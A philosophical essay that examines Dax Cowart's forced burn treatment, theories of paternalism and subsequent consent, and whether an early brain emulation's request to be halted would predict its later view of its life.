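The philosopher Dan Moller raised a different worry in "Love and Death" (2007), which discusses evidence that many people recover quickly after a husband or wife dies. Moller thought this resilience had a drawback, because people who have recovered may no longer fully see how much they lost. A contented man blinded by an injury might likewise underrate what his sight had been worth. This is a good reason not to treat his contentment as proof that the injury did little harm, but it is a weaker objection to the argument for forced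 treatment, which requires only that his life after the injury was worth having.

Memories of pain also fade, as Cowart's did, so a survivor deciding whether his life afterward was worth the treatment may underestimate both what he lost and what he suffered.

In "Disability and Adaptive Preference" (2009), Elizabeth Barnes objects to explaining away disabled people's contentment as sour grapes. In the fable, the fox is wrong to call the grapes sour because they are sweet. Anyone who says that a contented deaf woman is making the same mistake must already believe that hearing would make her life better, so they cannot use her supposed self-deception to prove that deafness is bad.

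Harman agrees with Barnes that the deaf woman's preference for her own life is not misguided, but she draws a different conclusion. She thinks it can be reasonable to prefer the life that shaped you even if another life would have been better. If she is right, doctors should not dismiss disabled people's contentment, but they also cannot use it to settle whether disability makes a life worse.

In a 2002 paper, Paul Menzel and colleagues considered the practical question of how much weight to give the ratings of patients who have adapted. They argued that not all parts of adaptation deserve the same weight. Learning new skills, finding new activities and choosing new goals can improve a life. Denying how ill one is, or forgetting what good health was like, can raise a patient's rating without improving the patient's life. Lowered expectations are harder to classify, because they may reflect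 either wisdom or defeat.

Most of what we know about Cowart's adaptation, such as his law career and marriage, is the kind that deserves weight. Some response shift may have raised his opinion of his life, but it could hardly account for his career or marriage. The sour grapes objection is therefore a poor reason to doubt that his later life was good.

### Does enough good justify force?

Even if the treatment was good for Cowart on balance, counting the pain, whether his doctors were justified in forcing it on him depends on what kind of refusal they were overriding. Weak (or soft) paternalism means interfering with a choice that ignorance, shock or mental illness has seriously impaired. Hard paternalism means interfering with a choice that a capable and informed person has made freely.

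Weak paternalism is much easier to defend. Mill thought that a passer-by could seize a man who was about to cross an unsafe bridge and turn him back if there was no time to warn him. According to *Autonomy and Paternalism*, a student thesis (Phipps-Morgan, 2012), the philosopher Joel Feinberg held that the passer-by must let the man go once it is clear that he knows the danger and is acting voluntarily.

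Cowart's doctors may have been in the passer-by's position in the summer of 1973, when he was in shock and newly bereaved. By the time White examined him, they had been treating him despite his refusals for at least eight months.

The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that if the man on the bridge condemns the interference, it is wrong to continue it, but it was not wrong to stop him in the first place, provided that nobody knew beforehand that he would object. On this view, the doctors could justify treating Cowart at first, but not after he had told them to stop while capable of deciding for himself.

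Defending Cowart's forced treatment in the later months requires hard paternalism. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg, among its leading opponents, denied that preventing people from harming themselves is always a good reason to make something a crime. But Pope (2002) argues in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* that it can be justified if all seven of his conditions are met. Bullock (2012) defends it in medicine, arguing that doctors may interfere when a patient's decision conflicts with her best interests.

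Defenders of such views must explain why a benefit to the patient gives someone else the authority to impose it. If the size of the benefit were enough, doctors could force a blood transfusion on any young Jehovah's Witness who would otherwise die. Phipps-Morgan accepts this conclusion. She argues that a fully rational person would choose whatever made their life go best, and that nobody can have a good life without living to a normal age.

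She makes an exception for patients who cannot regain good health, and would respect their refusals because no treatment can give them everything she thinks a good life requires. By that standard, Cowart might have been free to refuse because he would remain blind, while a Jehovah's Witness who could recover completely would not be free to refuse. This would give disabled people more freedom to refuse treatment, but on the assumption that they cannot have fully good lives, and Cowart's later life is evidence against that.

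### Consent after the event

Some philosophers have tried to justify force without hard paternalism by appealing to the patient's later agreement. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will eventually see that they were right. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, built a general theory on this idea. She assumed that people have a right not to be interfered with, and argued that their actual consent can make interference permissible.

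*Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) quotes her conditions for consent. A person may consent beforehand or afterwards. Later consent also includes cases where he would agree if asked or if given relevant information. A man pulled back from the unsafe bridge would probably consent as soon as he learned that it was unsafe.

Cowart did not consent in any of these ways, even after he knew how his life had turned out. Carter deals separately with people who are not competent to decide, so she might still have allowed the doctors to treat him in the first weeks, but her theory counts against the rest of the treatment.

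Cowart's later happiness did not amount to consent, and Chwang's *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009) shows why. In an example Chwang takes from Van De Veer, thugs knock a traveller unconscious, and he misses a plane that later explodes. The traveller can be very glad he missed the plane and still think the thugs wronged him. In Chwang's view, consenting afterwards means no longer minding what someone did, and so giving up any claim to compensation. Cowart was happy but still minded that his refusal had been overridden.

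Chwang wrote his paper to revive the theory and answers two objections that had nearly discredited it. One is that interference can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. For example, a cult could force its beliefs on children who later approved of their upbringing. Phipps-Morgan reports that Carter excludes approval caused by the interference itself, including approval obtained by brainwashing a person, distorting his desires or withholding information.

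Applied strictly, Carter's rule would make later consent useless as a defence of life-saving treatment, since the patient can approve only because the treatment kept him alive. Chwang's version is more workable because it excludes approval only if the person's own reasoning was bypassed, and burn treatment does not bypass it. Even so, a survivor may approve because he wants to believe that his suffering had a purpose, or because he depends on relatives who consented for him. Cowart had both reasons to approve, and he went home to the care of the mother who had authorised his treatment. His judgement is more credible because he still did not approve.

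Evidence from later approval also has a survivorship bias, because a patient whose doctors honour his refusal will die and cannot tell them they were right.

The other objection is that the patient's approval comes too late to guide the decision to treat him. Van De Veer argued that a person keeps a right until he gives it up, so it is mysterious how something he says years later could remove a right he had at the time. The patient might also die before he could consent. If lightning killed him the day after treatment, it would be strange for his death to make the treatment wrong.

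Chwang replies that people often act on what they reasonably expect to happen. A bank lends money because it expects repayment, and the loan was not wrong even if lightning then strikes the borrower and he cannot repay. Chwang thinks good evidence that a patient will consent later could similarly justify a doctor in treating the patient now.

The comparison with a bank leaves out the most important feature of Cowart's case, which is that he was refusing the treatment while the doctors gave it. A borrower agrees to the loan when he takes it. The philosopher Douglas Husak, whom Phipps-Morgan quotes, points out that even a reasonable prediction of consent may be wrong, because free people can make choices that nobody expected. Cowart's doctors had very good evidence of what he wanted in 1974, but they could only guess whether he would later approve, and in 1996 he did not.

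Chwang also accepts that later consent does not always outweigh an earlier refusal. He discusses a man who has sex with women against their will because he is sure they will not mind afterwards. Chwang agrees that this is rape, and explains that a refusal at the time carries special weight when the act is so intimate. Forcing a conscious man into a bath and cutting away his tissue is also an extreme invasion of his body, so it is hard to see why his refusal should carry less weight.

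### The "thank you" theory

The psychiatrist Alan Stone gave the idea of later approval its best-known medical form, the "thank you" theory of paternalistic intervention. Owen, David and colleagues (2009) explain in *Retrospective views of psychiatric in-patients regaining mental capacity* that the theory allows a doctor to override a refusal only if the patient lacks the capacity to refuse and the treatment is likely to help. The patient is expected to thank the doctor after recovering. So the theory never applied to capable patients, and could at most have justified Cowart's treatment early on.

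Owen and colleagues measured how common such approval is at the Maudsley Hospital in London. They assessed 200 newly admitted psychiatric patients and found that 115 lacked the capacity to make the main decision about their treatment. About a month later, or at discharge if that came first, they interviewed 94 of the 115 again and asked them whether the right decisions had been made on their behalf.

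| At the second interview | Number who answered | Said the right decisions had been taken |
|---|---|---|
| Had regained capacity | 35 | 29 (83%) |
| Still lacked capacity | 49 | 20 (41%) |

Among those who had regained capacity, approval was about as common in patients admitted under the Mental Health Act, which allows compulsory treatment, as in those admitted informally. Of the 21 compulsory patients in this group, 17 agreed that the doctors' decisions had been right for them. But four of the 20 who answered a further question thought doctors had decided for them when they could have decided for themselves.

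The 83 per cent figure is encouraging, but it describes the patients who had recovered best. People may see more clearly once they regain capacity, or they may simply approve of a treatment that worked. Owen and colleagues acknowledge that patients who had not regained capacity after a month of treatment might have had some reason to be dissatisfied with it. Across all 115 patients, between 43 and 70 per cent would have approved, depending on what the 31 who gave no answer would have said.

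Some patients may also have said what they thought would get them out of hospital sooner, although the researchers told them that their answers would not affect their care. Approval may also change with time. Owen and colleagues cite a larger British study in which only 40 per cent of patients thought, a year later, that their compulsory admission had been justified. That study did not check whether the patients had capacity when they answered.

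Other studies found less gratitude than the name of Stone's theory suggests. Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory*, interviewed 60 patients again when they left an American state hospital. Just under 40 were involuntary patients who had at first doubted that the hospital would help, and only 15 of these had come to see their stay as helpful.

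*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* reports that patients coerced into hospital did not seem grateful, even if they later decided that they had needed to be there. Their sense of having been coerced did not fade either. Like Cowart, they could come to see that doctors had been right about something important without being grateful for being forced.

None of these psychiatric studies followed people who clearly had the capacity to decide when they refused treatment. The studies offer some support for treating a patient while he lacks that capacity, but they cannot show how often a capable patient would later approve of a doctor who overrode his refusal.

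### Contentment without endorsement

Cowart's case is hard for both sides. People who defend the doctors can point to his later happiness, but he always denied that it justified treating him against his will. People who defend his right to refuse treatment have to accept that he would have missed more than thirty good years if the doctors had respected his refusal.

Neither Cowart's lasting objection nor his later happiness proves whether the doctors were right. Harman asks whether an experience could be so horrible that a person might reasonably regret it even though it was best for her. She considers torture but finds no convincing example, and she leaves the question open. Cowart's treatment may be one. He told Burt's audience that the pain had been "pure hell". The doctors could accept that it was reasonable for him to say he would never go through the treatment again, and still believe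 that it had been best for him.

Defenders of the treatment could add that Cowart's life went well for far longer than it went badly, and that he refused treatment partly because he badly misjudged what his life would be like. In the early weeks, his shock and grief gave the doctors serious reason to doubt that he could decide at all. If they had let him die, neither he nor they could have corrected the mistake.

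This argument is a strong case for keeping him alive at first, relieving his pain, and arguing with him about what a blind man could do. It is a much weaker defence of the later treatment, when he had refused consistently for months and the staff had still not controlled his pain. A doctor who forces treatment on a patient because the future will make up for it is deciding how much someone else should suffer. Cowart thought the future was not worth the pain, and nobody else was better placed to judge how much of it he should bear.

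A doctor could have predicted Cowart's future better than he did and still have lacked the authority to decide for him. James Childress and Courtney Campbell raised the question of authority in the title of their chapter of the 1989 volume *Dax's Case*, "Who Is a Doctor to Decide Whether a Person Lives or Dies?" Engelhardt's chapter in the same book, "Freedom vs. Best Interest", concerns the same conflict. In his 1975 commentary on the case, Engelhardt had already acknowledged that if competent adults are free to refuse treatment, some will die who would have regretted the choice had they lived. He thought respecting their freedom meant accepting this. Cowart knew he might have been one of those people, and he still wanted the choice.

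## Would an early emulation's request to be halted predict its later view?

A case like Cowart's could one day arise with an emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce the workings of its mind. Soon after starting up, the emulation might ask its operator to halt it. The operator could then reason, as Cowart's doctors might have, that people who want to die after a catastrophe often come to value their lives.

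Nobody has emulated a human brain, so any prediction about whether an emulation's early wishes would last has to rely on an analogy with injured people. Philosophers have written about what people would owe to a damaged emulation, but much less about this question.

### What an emulation would be

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. Both give the same outputs as a brain, but an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation may work quite differently inside. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would find the actual memory or report that it had none. The language model might also write "please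 stop" because the diarist wrote that way, without anything like the pain that made Cowart ask for his treatment to end.

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to map its connections and work out how its cells behave. With present methods, mapping the connections means slicing up a dead brain. Zanichelli and colleagues would require a model to include at least about 95 per cent of the neurons, connect them as they are connected in the real brain, and run on the timescale of their electrical spikes. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, so a model could meet this minimum standard and still be a poor copy.

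Researchers are a long way from emulating a person's brain. According to the companion website to the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. Supercomputers have run models with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but those models can't have had any actual person's wiring.

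Emulation of fruit flies is much further along, and in March 2026 many people online believed that a company had uploaded one. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons connected to a virtual body, which walks to food, stops to groom itself and eats. Eon acknowledges that the model largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal changes. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on emulation, objected that the body already contained programs for walking and grooming, so even random signals from the brain model could have produced lifelike behaviour. In September, after a new map of a male fly's nervous system inspired another round of demonstrations, Mineault (2026) still had to tell readers in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

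In November, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Under Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, this model would be a simulation rather than an emulation if it only predicts the brain's activity.

Max Schons, one of the report's authors, has tentatively estimated that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay that quotes him, argues that even far more capable AI would need about a year to produce one, because tissue takes time to prepare and scan.

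### Patients without a cure

An emulation might not have experiences at all. Chomanski cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who argues that consciousness may depend on features of living cells that a model of the brain's wiring would leave out. As a precaution, the computational neuroscientist and philosopher Anders Sandberg would assume that an emulation may have whatever mental properties the original had, and treat it accordingly. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones.

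In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that early brain scans might be flawed and lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his argument that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a human being, it is wrong to do the same to the equivalent emulation. The world might then have many emulated "patients" who need significant resources but have no "realistic chance of a 'cure'".

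Sandberg's argument depends on a condition that often doesn't hold when a patient asks to die. Doctors may turn off a ventilator when a patient with decisional capacity wants this, as they eventually did for Ms B. An emulation needs computing power as continuously as she needed the ventilator, so stopping it on request looks more like withdrawing life support than like killing. By Sandberg's analogy, an emulation with decisional capacity could refuse to go on running. The incurable patients in his analogy would be a harder problem if they couldn't make or communicate such a decision. In a 2013 talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he said that some emulations might have "existences not worth experiencing" or be unable to express their wishes, and asked whether people should shut them down or store them indefinitely.

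Even an emulation that could express its wishes could not enforce them. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares emulations with very small children, who depend on others for their survival. Unlike small children, an emulation might have an adult's mind and stay dependent for as long as it ran. Chomanski starts from a definition on which one person is vulnerable to another if the first needs something that only the second can provide, and the second is free to withhold it.

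An emulation that wanted to stop would fit this definition closely. Cowart could fight the staff but still could not get to a telephone. An emulation might have no way to resist, and its operator might control all its communication with the outside world. Chomanski thinks people are less vulnerable when several independent parties can give them what they need, and he prefers competing institutions to a single authority. If he is right, an emulation would be safer when someone other than its operator could receive a halt request and act on it.

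The operator might also have a commercial reason to ignore a request to be halted. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers to sell her work. When she makes choices the company dislikes during safety testing, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. Bradley and Saad point out that the company has an incentive to prevent "the appearance that Emma is suffering", which is different from preventing the suffering.

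Bradley and Saad don't predict that a typical emulation would live like Emma. But if removing an emulation's halt requests is easier than removing their causes, the operator has an incentive to remove the requests, and an outsider learns little from hearing none.

### The argument from Cowart

Applied to an early emulation, the argument would run:

1. People who have just suffered a catastrophic injury tend to underestimate how good their later lives will be.
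2. An early emulation would resemble a person who has just suffered a catastrophic injury.
3. So an early emulation's halt request is weak evidence of what it would think later.

The first premise is less secure than Cowart's history makes it look. Peeters and colleagues followed people with new amputations or colostomies and found that they had expected to improve more than they did. Nobody knows how many patients who ask to die later change their minds.

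If a halt request is poor evidence of the emulation's later view, that view could be anything, including a stronger wish to stop. An operator would need separate evidence that the emulation can adapt before claiming that it would probably be glad to go on.

The second premise has some support, because an emulation would wake without its old body, perhaps without properly working senses, and wholly dependent on strangers. But injured people adapt because they have brains that can change and, if they are lucky, circumstances that help, and an early emulation may have neither.

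### What it would need in order to adapt

A blind man who comes to enjoy his life has had to learn many things, including how to work, how to get around and what he can stop worrying about. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explains that most existing brain models keep the connections between neurons fixed. Such a model can respond to events but can't learn or form new memories, and it may behave plausibly only for seconds or minutes. The rules by which real connections change over hours and days are very hard to discover, because the methods that show individual connections in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can look only once.

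People may also adapt because a loss gradually stops drawing their attention. This probably depends partly on neuromodulators, chemicals that change how large groups of neurons respond and affect alertness and mood. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely omit them. Without them, an emulation might notice its missing body as sharply after a year as on the first day, or be unable to keep its attention on anything.

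Pain relief could be easier or harder for an emulation than for a patient on a burn ward. Sandberg suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers, or leaving out the systems that produce pain. An operator who understood the model well might end an emulation's pain instantly. But morphine acts on particular receptors, and if the model left those out, a virtual dose would do nothing. Bradley and Saad add that an emulation in training might spend long periods in states far outside the normal human range, where neuroscientists couldn't reliably tell whether it was suffering. They also expect that disabling its pain system would make it function worse.

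According to Gizmodo, an emulated brain would need a virtual body and surroundings to work properly. Eon Systems' emulated fly shows how crude the first ones may be. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon used only a few and set by hand how strongly each one moved the virtual body. A human emulation with a similar body might decide to pick up a cup and find its arm making a preset movement that roughly matched what it intended. Having such a body would not rule out a good life, since many locked-in patients have rated themselves as happy.

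Companionship may be the hardest thing to provide for the first emulation. People with similar injuries helped Larry McAfee choose to live, but there would be no earlier emulations to visit this one. The operator could make copies of it, but they would be just as new to this life. Its family might welcome it or regard it as an imitation of a relative who had died.

Adaptation would also take time, and Cowart's took about seven years. If engineers replaced the emulation with a better version every few months, no version would run long enough to show whether it could adapt.

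### A faithful emulation

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why a computer could not simulate an individual brain so well that it behaved indistinguishably from the original. If an emulation were that close, and also reproduced the way the brain changes with experience, it would inherit the person's capacity to adapt. It would also inherit the person's tendency to mispredict future feelings. When it thought about its future, it would probably dwell on the body it had lost and forget that its feelings about the loss would change.

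The argument from Cowart applies to this emulation about as well as it applies to a person. But people vary widely in how they adapt, and even a perfect copy of a resilient person might stay miserable in an empty virtual room. An operator would have to consider whose brain was copied and what sort of life the emulation could have.

A faithful copy of a capable adult would also normally have decision-making capacity, and a biased forecast of its future would not take that away. The forecast might be hard to correct, because nobody could tell the first emulation how earlier ones had fared, whereas Cowart's doctors could have told him about blind people who worked. The operator would therefore have no more evidence for optimism than the emulation had for pessimism.

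Before the scan, the original person might have left instructions to ignore any halt request made in the first year. Those instructions would show what the person had been willing to risk, but they would rest on a prediction about a life the person had not yet experienced. Someone who looked forward to life as an emulation could overestimate it as badly as Tobin underestimated life as a quadriplegic.

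### A flawed emulation

The first human emulations are more likely to be flawed. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for how connections between neurons change might still be coherent. It might resemble someone who had taken a drug for years, recognisably the same person but with altered learning, personality and control of emotion. Wrong rules might also push it into states that no biological brain can enter.

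An early emulation could hold a sensible conversation and still lack whatever makes grief fade. Or it might not share the common human tendency to overestimate how long misery will last, and correctly predict that its own would not lift. Human adaptation rates would not transfer to it, because they come from people with living human brains. An operator couldn't correct for this simply by lowering the rates, because a faulty emulation might instead always drift back to the same mild cheerfulness and so seem to adapt to anything.

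Unlike Cowart, an emulation with completely fixed connections could not get used to its situation. Its attitude would change only if its immediate state or its surroundings did, so if nobody repaired it or relieved its suffering, its request to be halted might be fairly good evidence of what it would say later.

The operator of a badly damaged emulation might not know whether its request to be halted expressed a wish. Carboncopies Foundation warned that the virtual fly's ready-made body could hide the failures of the brain model controlling it. Similarly, if engineers attached a language model to help a damaged emulation talk, a fluent plea to stop might come mostly from the language model, and so might a fluent statement a year later that the emulation was happy. The Foundation wants researchers to compare an emulation's internal activity with that of the biological brain, and not just look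 at its behaviour. For a human emulation, they would need detailed recordings from the original person, which no present method can provide for a whole brain.

A request to be halted may itself be a sign that the emulation is flawed. Suppose, to take invented figures, that half of 100 early emulations are flawed, and that 80 per cent of the flawed ones ask to stop but only 20 per cent of the faithful ones do. Fifty would then ask to stop, 40 of them flawed and 10 faithful, so the evidence from human patients would apply directly to only a fifth of those requests.

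Even if the operator knew that six of those ten would come to value their lives, the other 40 would remain unknown. Of the 50 who asked to be halted, anywhere from six to 46, or 12 to 92 per cent, could come to value their lives. The operator could narrow this range only by working out which emulations were faithful or by learning how the flawed ones develop.

### Adapting, repair and editing

If an emulation asks to be halted in January and seems content in June, it may have adapted as Cowart did, or engineers may have repaired a fault that was making it miserable or edited out its wish to be halted. Its answers in June could be the same in all three cases.

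If the emulation adapted, it would still be the same subject in the ordinary sense. It would remember asking to be halted and could explain what had changed.

A small repair would usually leave an emulation's memories and values intact. Suppose a wrong setting caused constant dizziness, the engineers corrected it, and the emulation felt well the next morning. Its relief would be no stranger than Cowart's when White helped him sleep. But its contentment would show that the repair worked, not that its earlier forecast was wrong. It had asked to escape a life with constant dizziness, and it might have been quite right about that life. The repair's success is a good reason to look for repairs, but not a reason to think that the emulation would have become content without one.

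After a large repair, the emulation that asked to be halted may no longer exist to change its mind. Engineers might go back to the original scan, fix a mistake in how they had processed it, and start again. The new emulation might be much closer to the person whose brain they scanned, but it would have no memory of the first one's suffering. Any contentment it felt would belong to a different patient, and the first emulation would have no later view. Live Science reports that Sandberg was unsure whether scientists might store a damaged emulation and try to make a better version. Some repairs fall between a small correction and a fresh start, such as replacing a third of an emulation's settings, and whether the same subject survives them may have no clear answer.

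Emma's company often resets her to an earlier state, and finds that for many office tasks she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. If she is cheerful after a reset, her mood is later in time but belongs to a stage of her life before the experiences the reset removed, so it does not show what she would have thought had she carried on. Emma is also a blend of thousands of people, so the engineers could not work out what counts as repairing her by looking at one original brain. They would have to decide for themselves what she ought to be like.

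If engineers weaken an emulation's wish to stop and change nothing else, it will seem content whether its life is good or bad, so its contentment is no evidence about its life. The same reasoning helps with doubtful cases, such as a change to the parts of the model that control mood. The emulation's good mood is evidence about its life if the change restores the original person's responses, because bad treatment can still make it unhappy, but not if the change keeps it cheerful whatever happens.

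An edited emulation might thank its operator, though such approval wouldn't count under Carter's rule. Bradley and Saad raise a related difficulty for developers who hope to shape an emulation until it agrees to its treatment. The emulation can't have agreed beforehand to the process that made it agree. And because its mind keeps changing drastically, its consent at one stage doesn't guarantee its consent at another.

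Copying would allow an experiment that is impossible with burn patients. An operator could copy an emulation that had asked to be halted, halt one copy, run the other for five years and then ask what it thought of the request. If the operator did this with every emulation that asked to be halted, the results would be free of survivorship bias. But each copy left running would have made the same request, so the operator could learn its later view only by forcing it to live through five years it had refused.

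### Waiting at a different speed

When Burt and Cowart argued about how long a doctor might make a patient wait, both could assume that an hour on the clock was an hour of experience for everyone. If an emulation's subjective time depends on how fast the computer runs it, its experience could run faster or slower than the clock. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that emulations could run at up to about five times real speed. Bradley and Saad mention a model of the cerebellum, part of the brain, that ran 600 times slower than the activity it represented.

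| Speed of the emulation | A one-week review would feel like | Seven years of experience would take |
|---|---|---|
| Five times real speed | Five weeks | About 17 months |
| Real speed | One week | Seven years |
| 600 times slower | About 17 minutes | 4,200 years |

Running an emulation faster would let people outside learn its later view sooner. If it needed as long as Cowart did, they would learn that view in 17 months, but the emulation would still have gone through seven years of misery. A fair limit on waiting would therefore have to be measured in the emulation's time. If an emulation ran 600 times slower than real time, a review would seem short to it, but nobody alive would ever learn whether it had adapted. Keeping it company would also be very hard, because a remark that felt to it like one minute would take ten hours. Sandberg had such problems in mind when he asked whether emulations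 should have a right to live in real time.

The wait would also cost money. The essay estimates that running one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. If that means an hour of clock time, seven years of experience at five times real speed would cost about $250 million to $1 billion. Computing may well be much cheaper by then. At similar prices, though, an operator would be tempted to accept a halt request too readily if the emulation was unprofitable, and to ignore the request if it was profitable.

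Unlike a burn surgeon, an operator could also halt the patient and store him. An emulation would feel nothing in storage, so the operator could halt it at once and let others spend months looking for a repair or better pain relief. Sandberg observes that death is usually bad partly because it ends experience irreversibly, and a stored emulation still has a chance of a later life.

An emulation can't adapt while it is paused, however. It will restart in exactly the state in which it asked to stop, and it will presumably ask again unless someone has changed its condition or surroundings. It also depends on someone to look after its files and care enough to restart it. If it asked never to run again, restarting it to see whether it still felt the same way would override that request.

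### Suffering now and fearing the future

An emulation, like Cowart, might ask to be halted because it expects a bad life or because it cannot bear its present pain. If it predicted that it would never get used to its condition, years of contentment would prove it wrong, but they would not disprove its report that the pain was unbearable when it asked.

An operator could try to find out which reason mattered more by relieving the suffering and asking again. If relief was not yet available, the operator could pause the emulation until it was. If the emulation no longer wanted to stop, its request had mainly been about its state at the time. If it still wanted to stop when it was comfortable, its expectations or values were probably more important, and better information, company or a more usable body might change its mind. Ms B's relief that she did not yet have to say goodbye suggests that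 a single calm answer can be misleading.

Current suffering may be more likely to prompt an early emulation's request than a burn patient's. Doctors know a good deal about treating burn pain, but nobody would yet know how to treat the faults of a new kind of damaged mind. If the operator can't relieve the suffering, the emulation's later view has little bearing on the request, because the emulation is asking not to go through the time in between.

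An operator might be tempted to let an emulation suffer and then erase its memory of the suffering, whereas Cowart's memory of his pain had only faded. An emulation with no such memory might sincerely say that carrying on had been worthwhile, but it would not know what it had been through.
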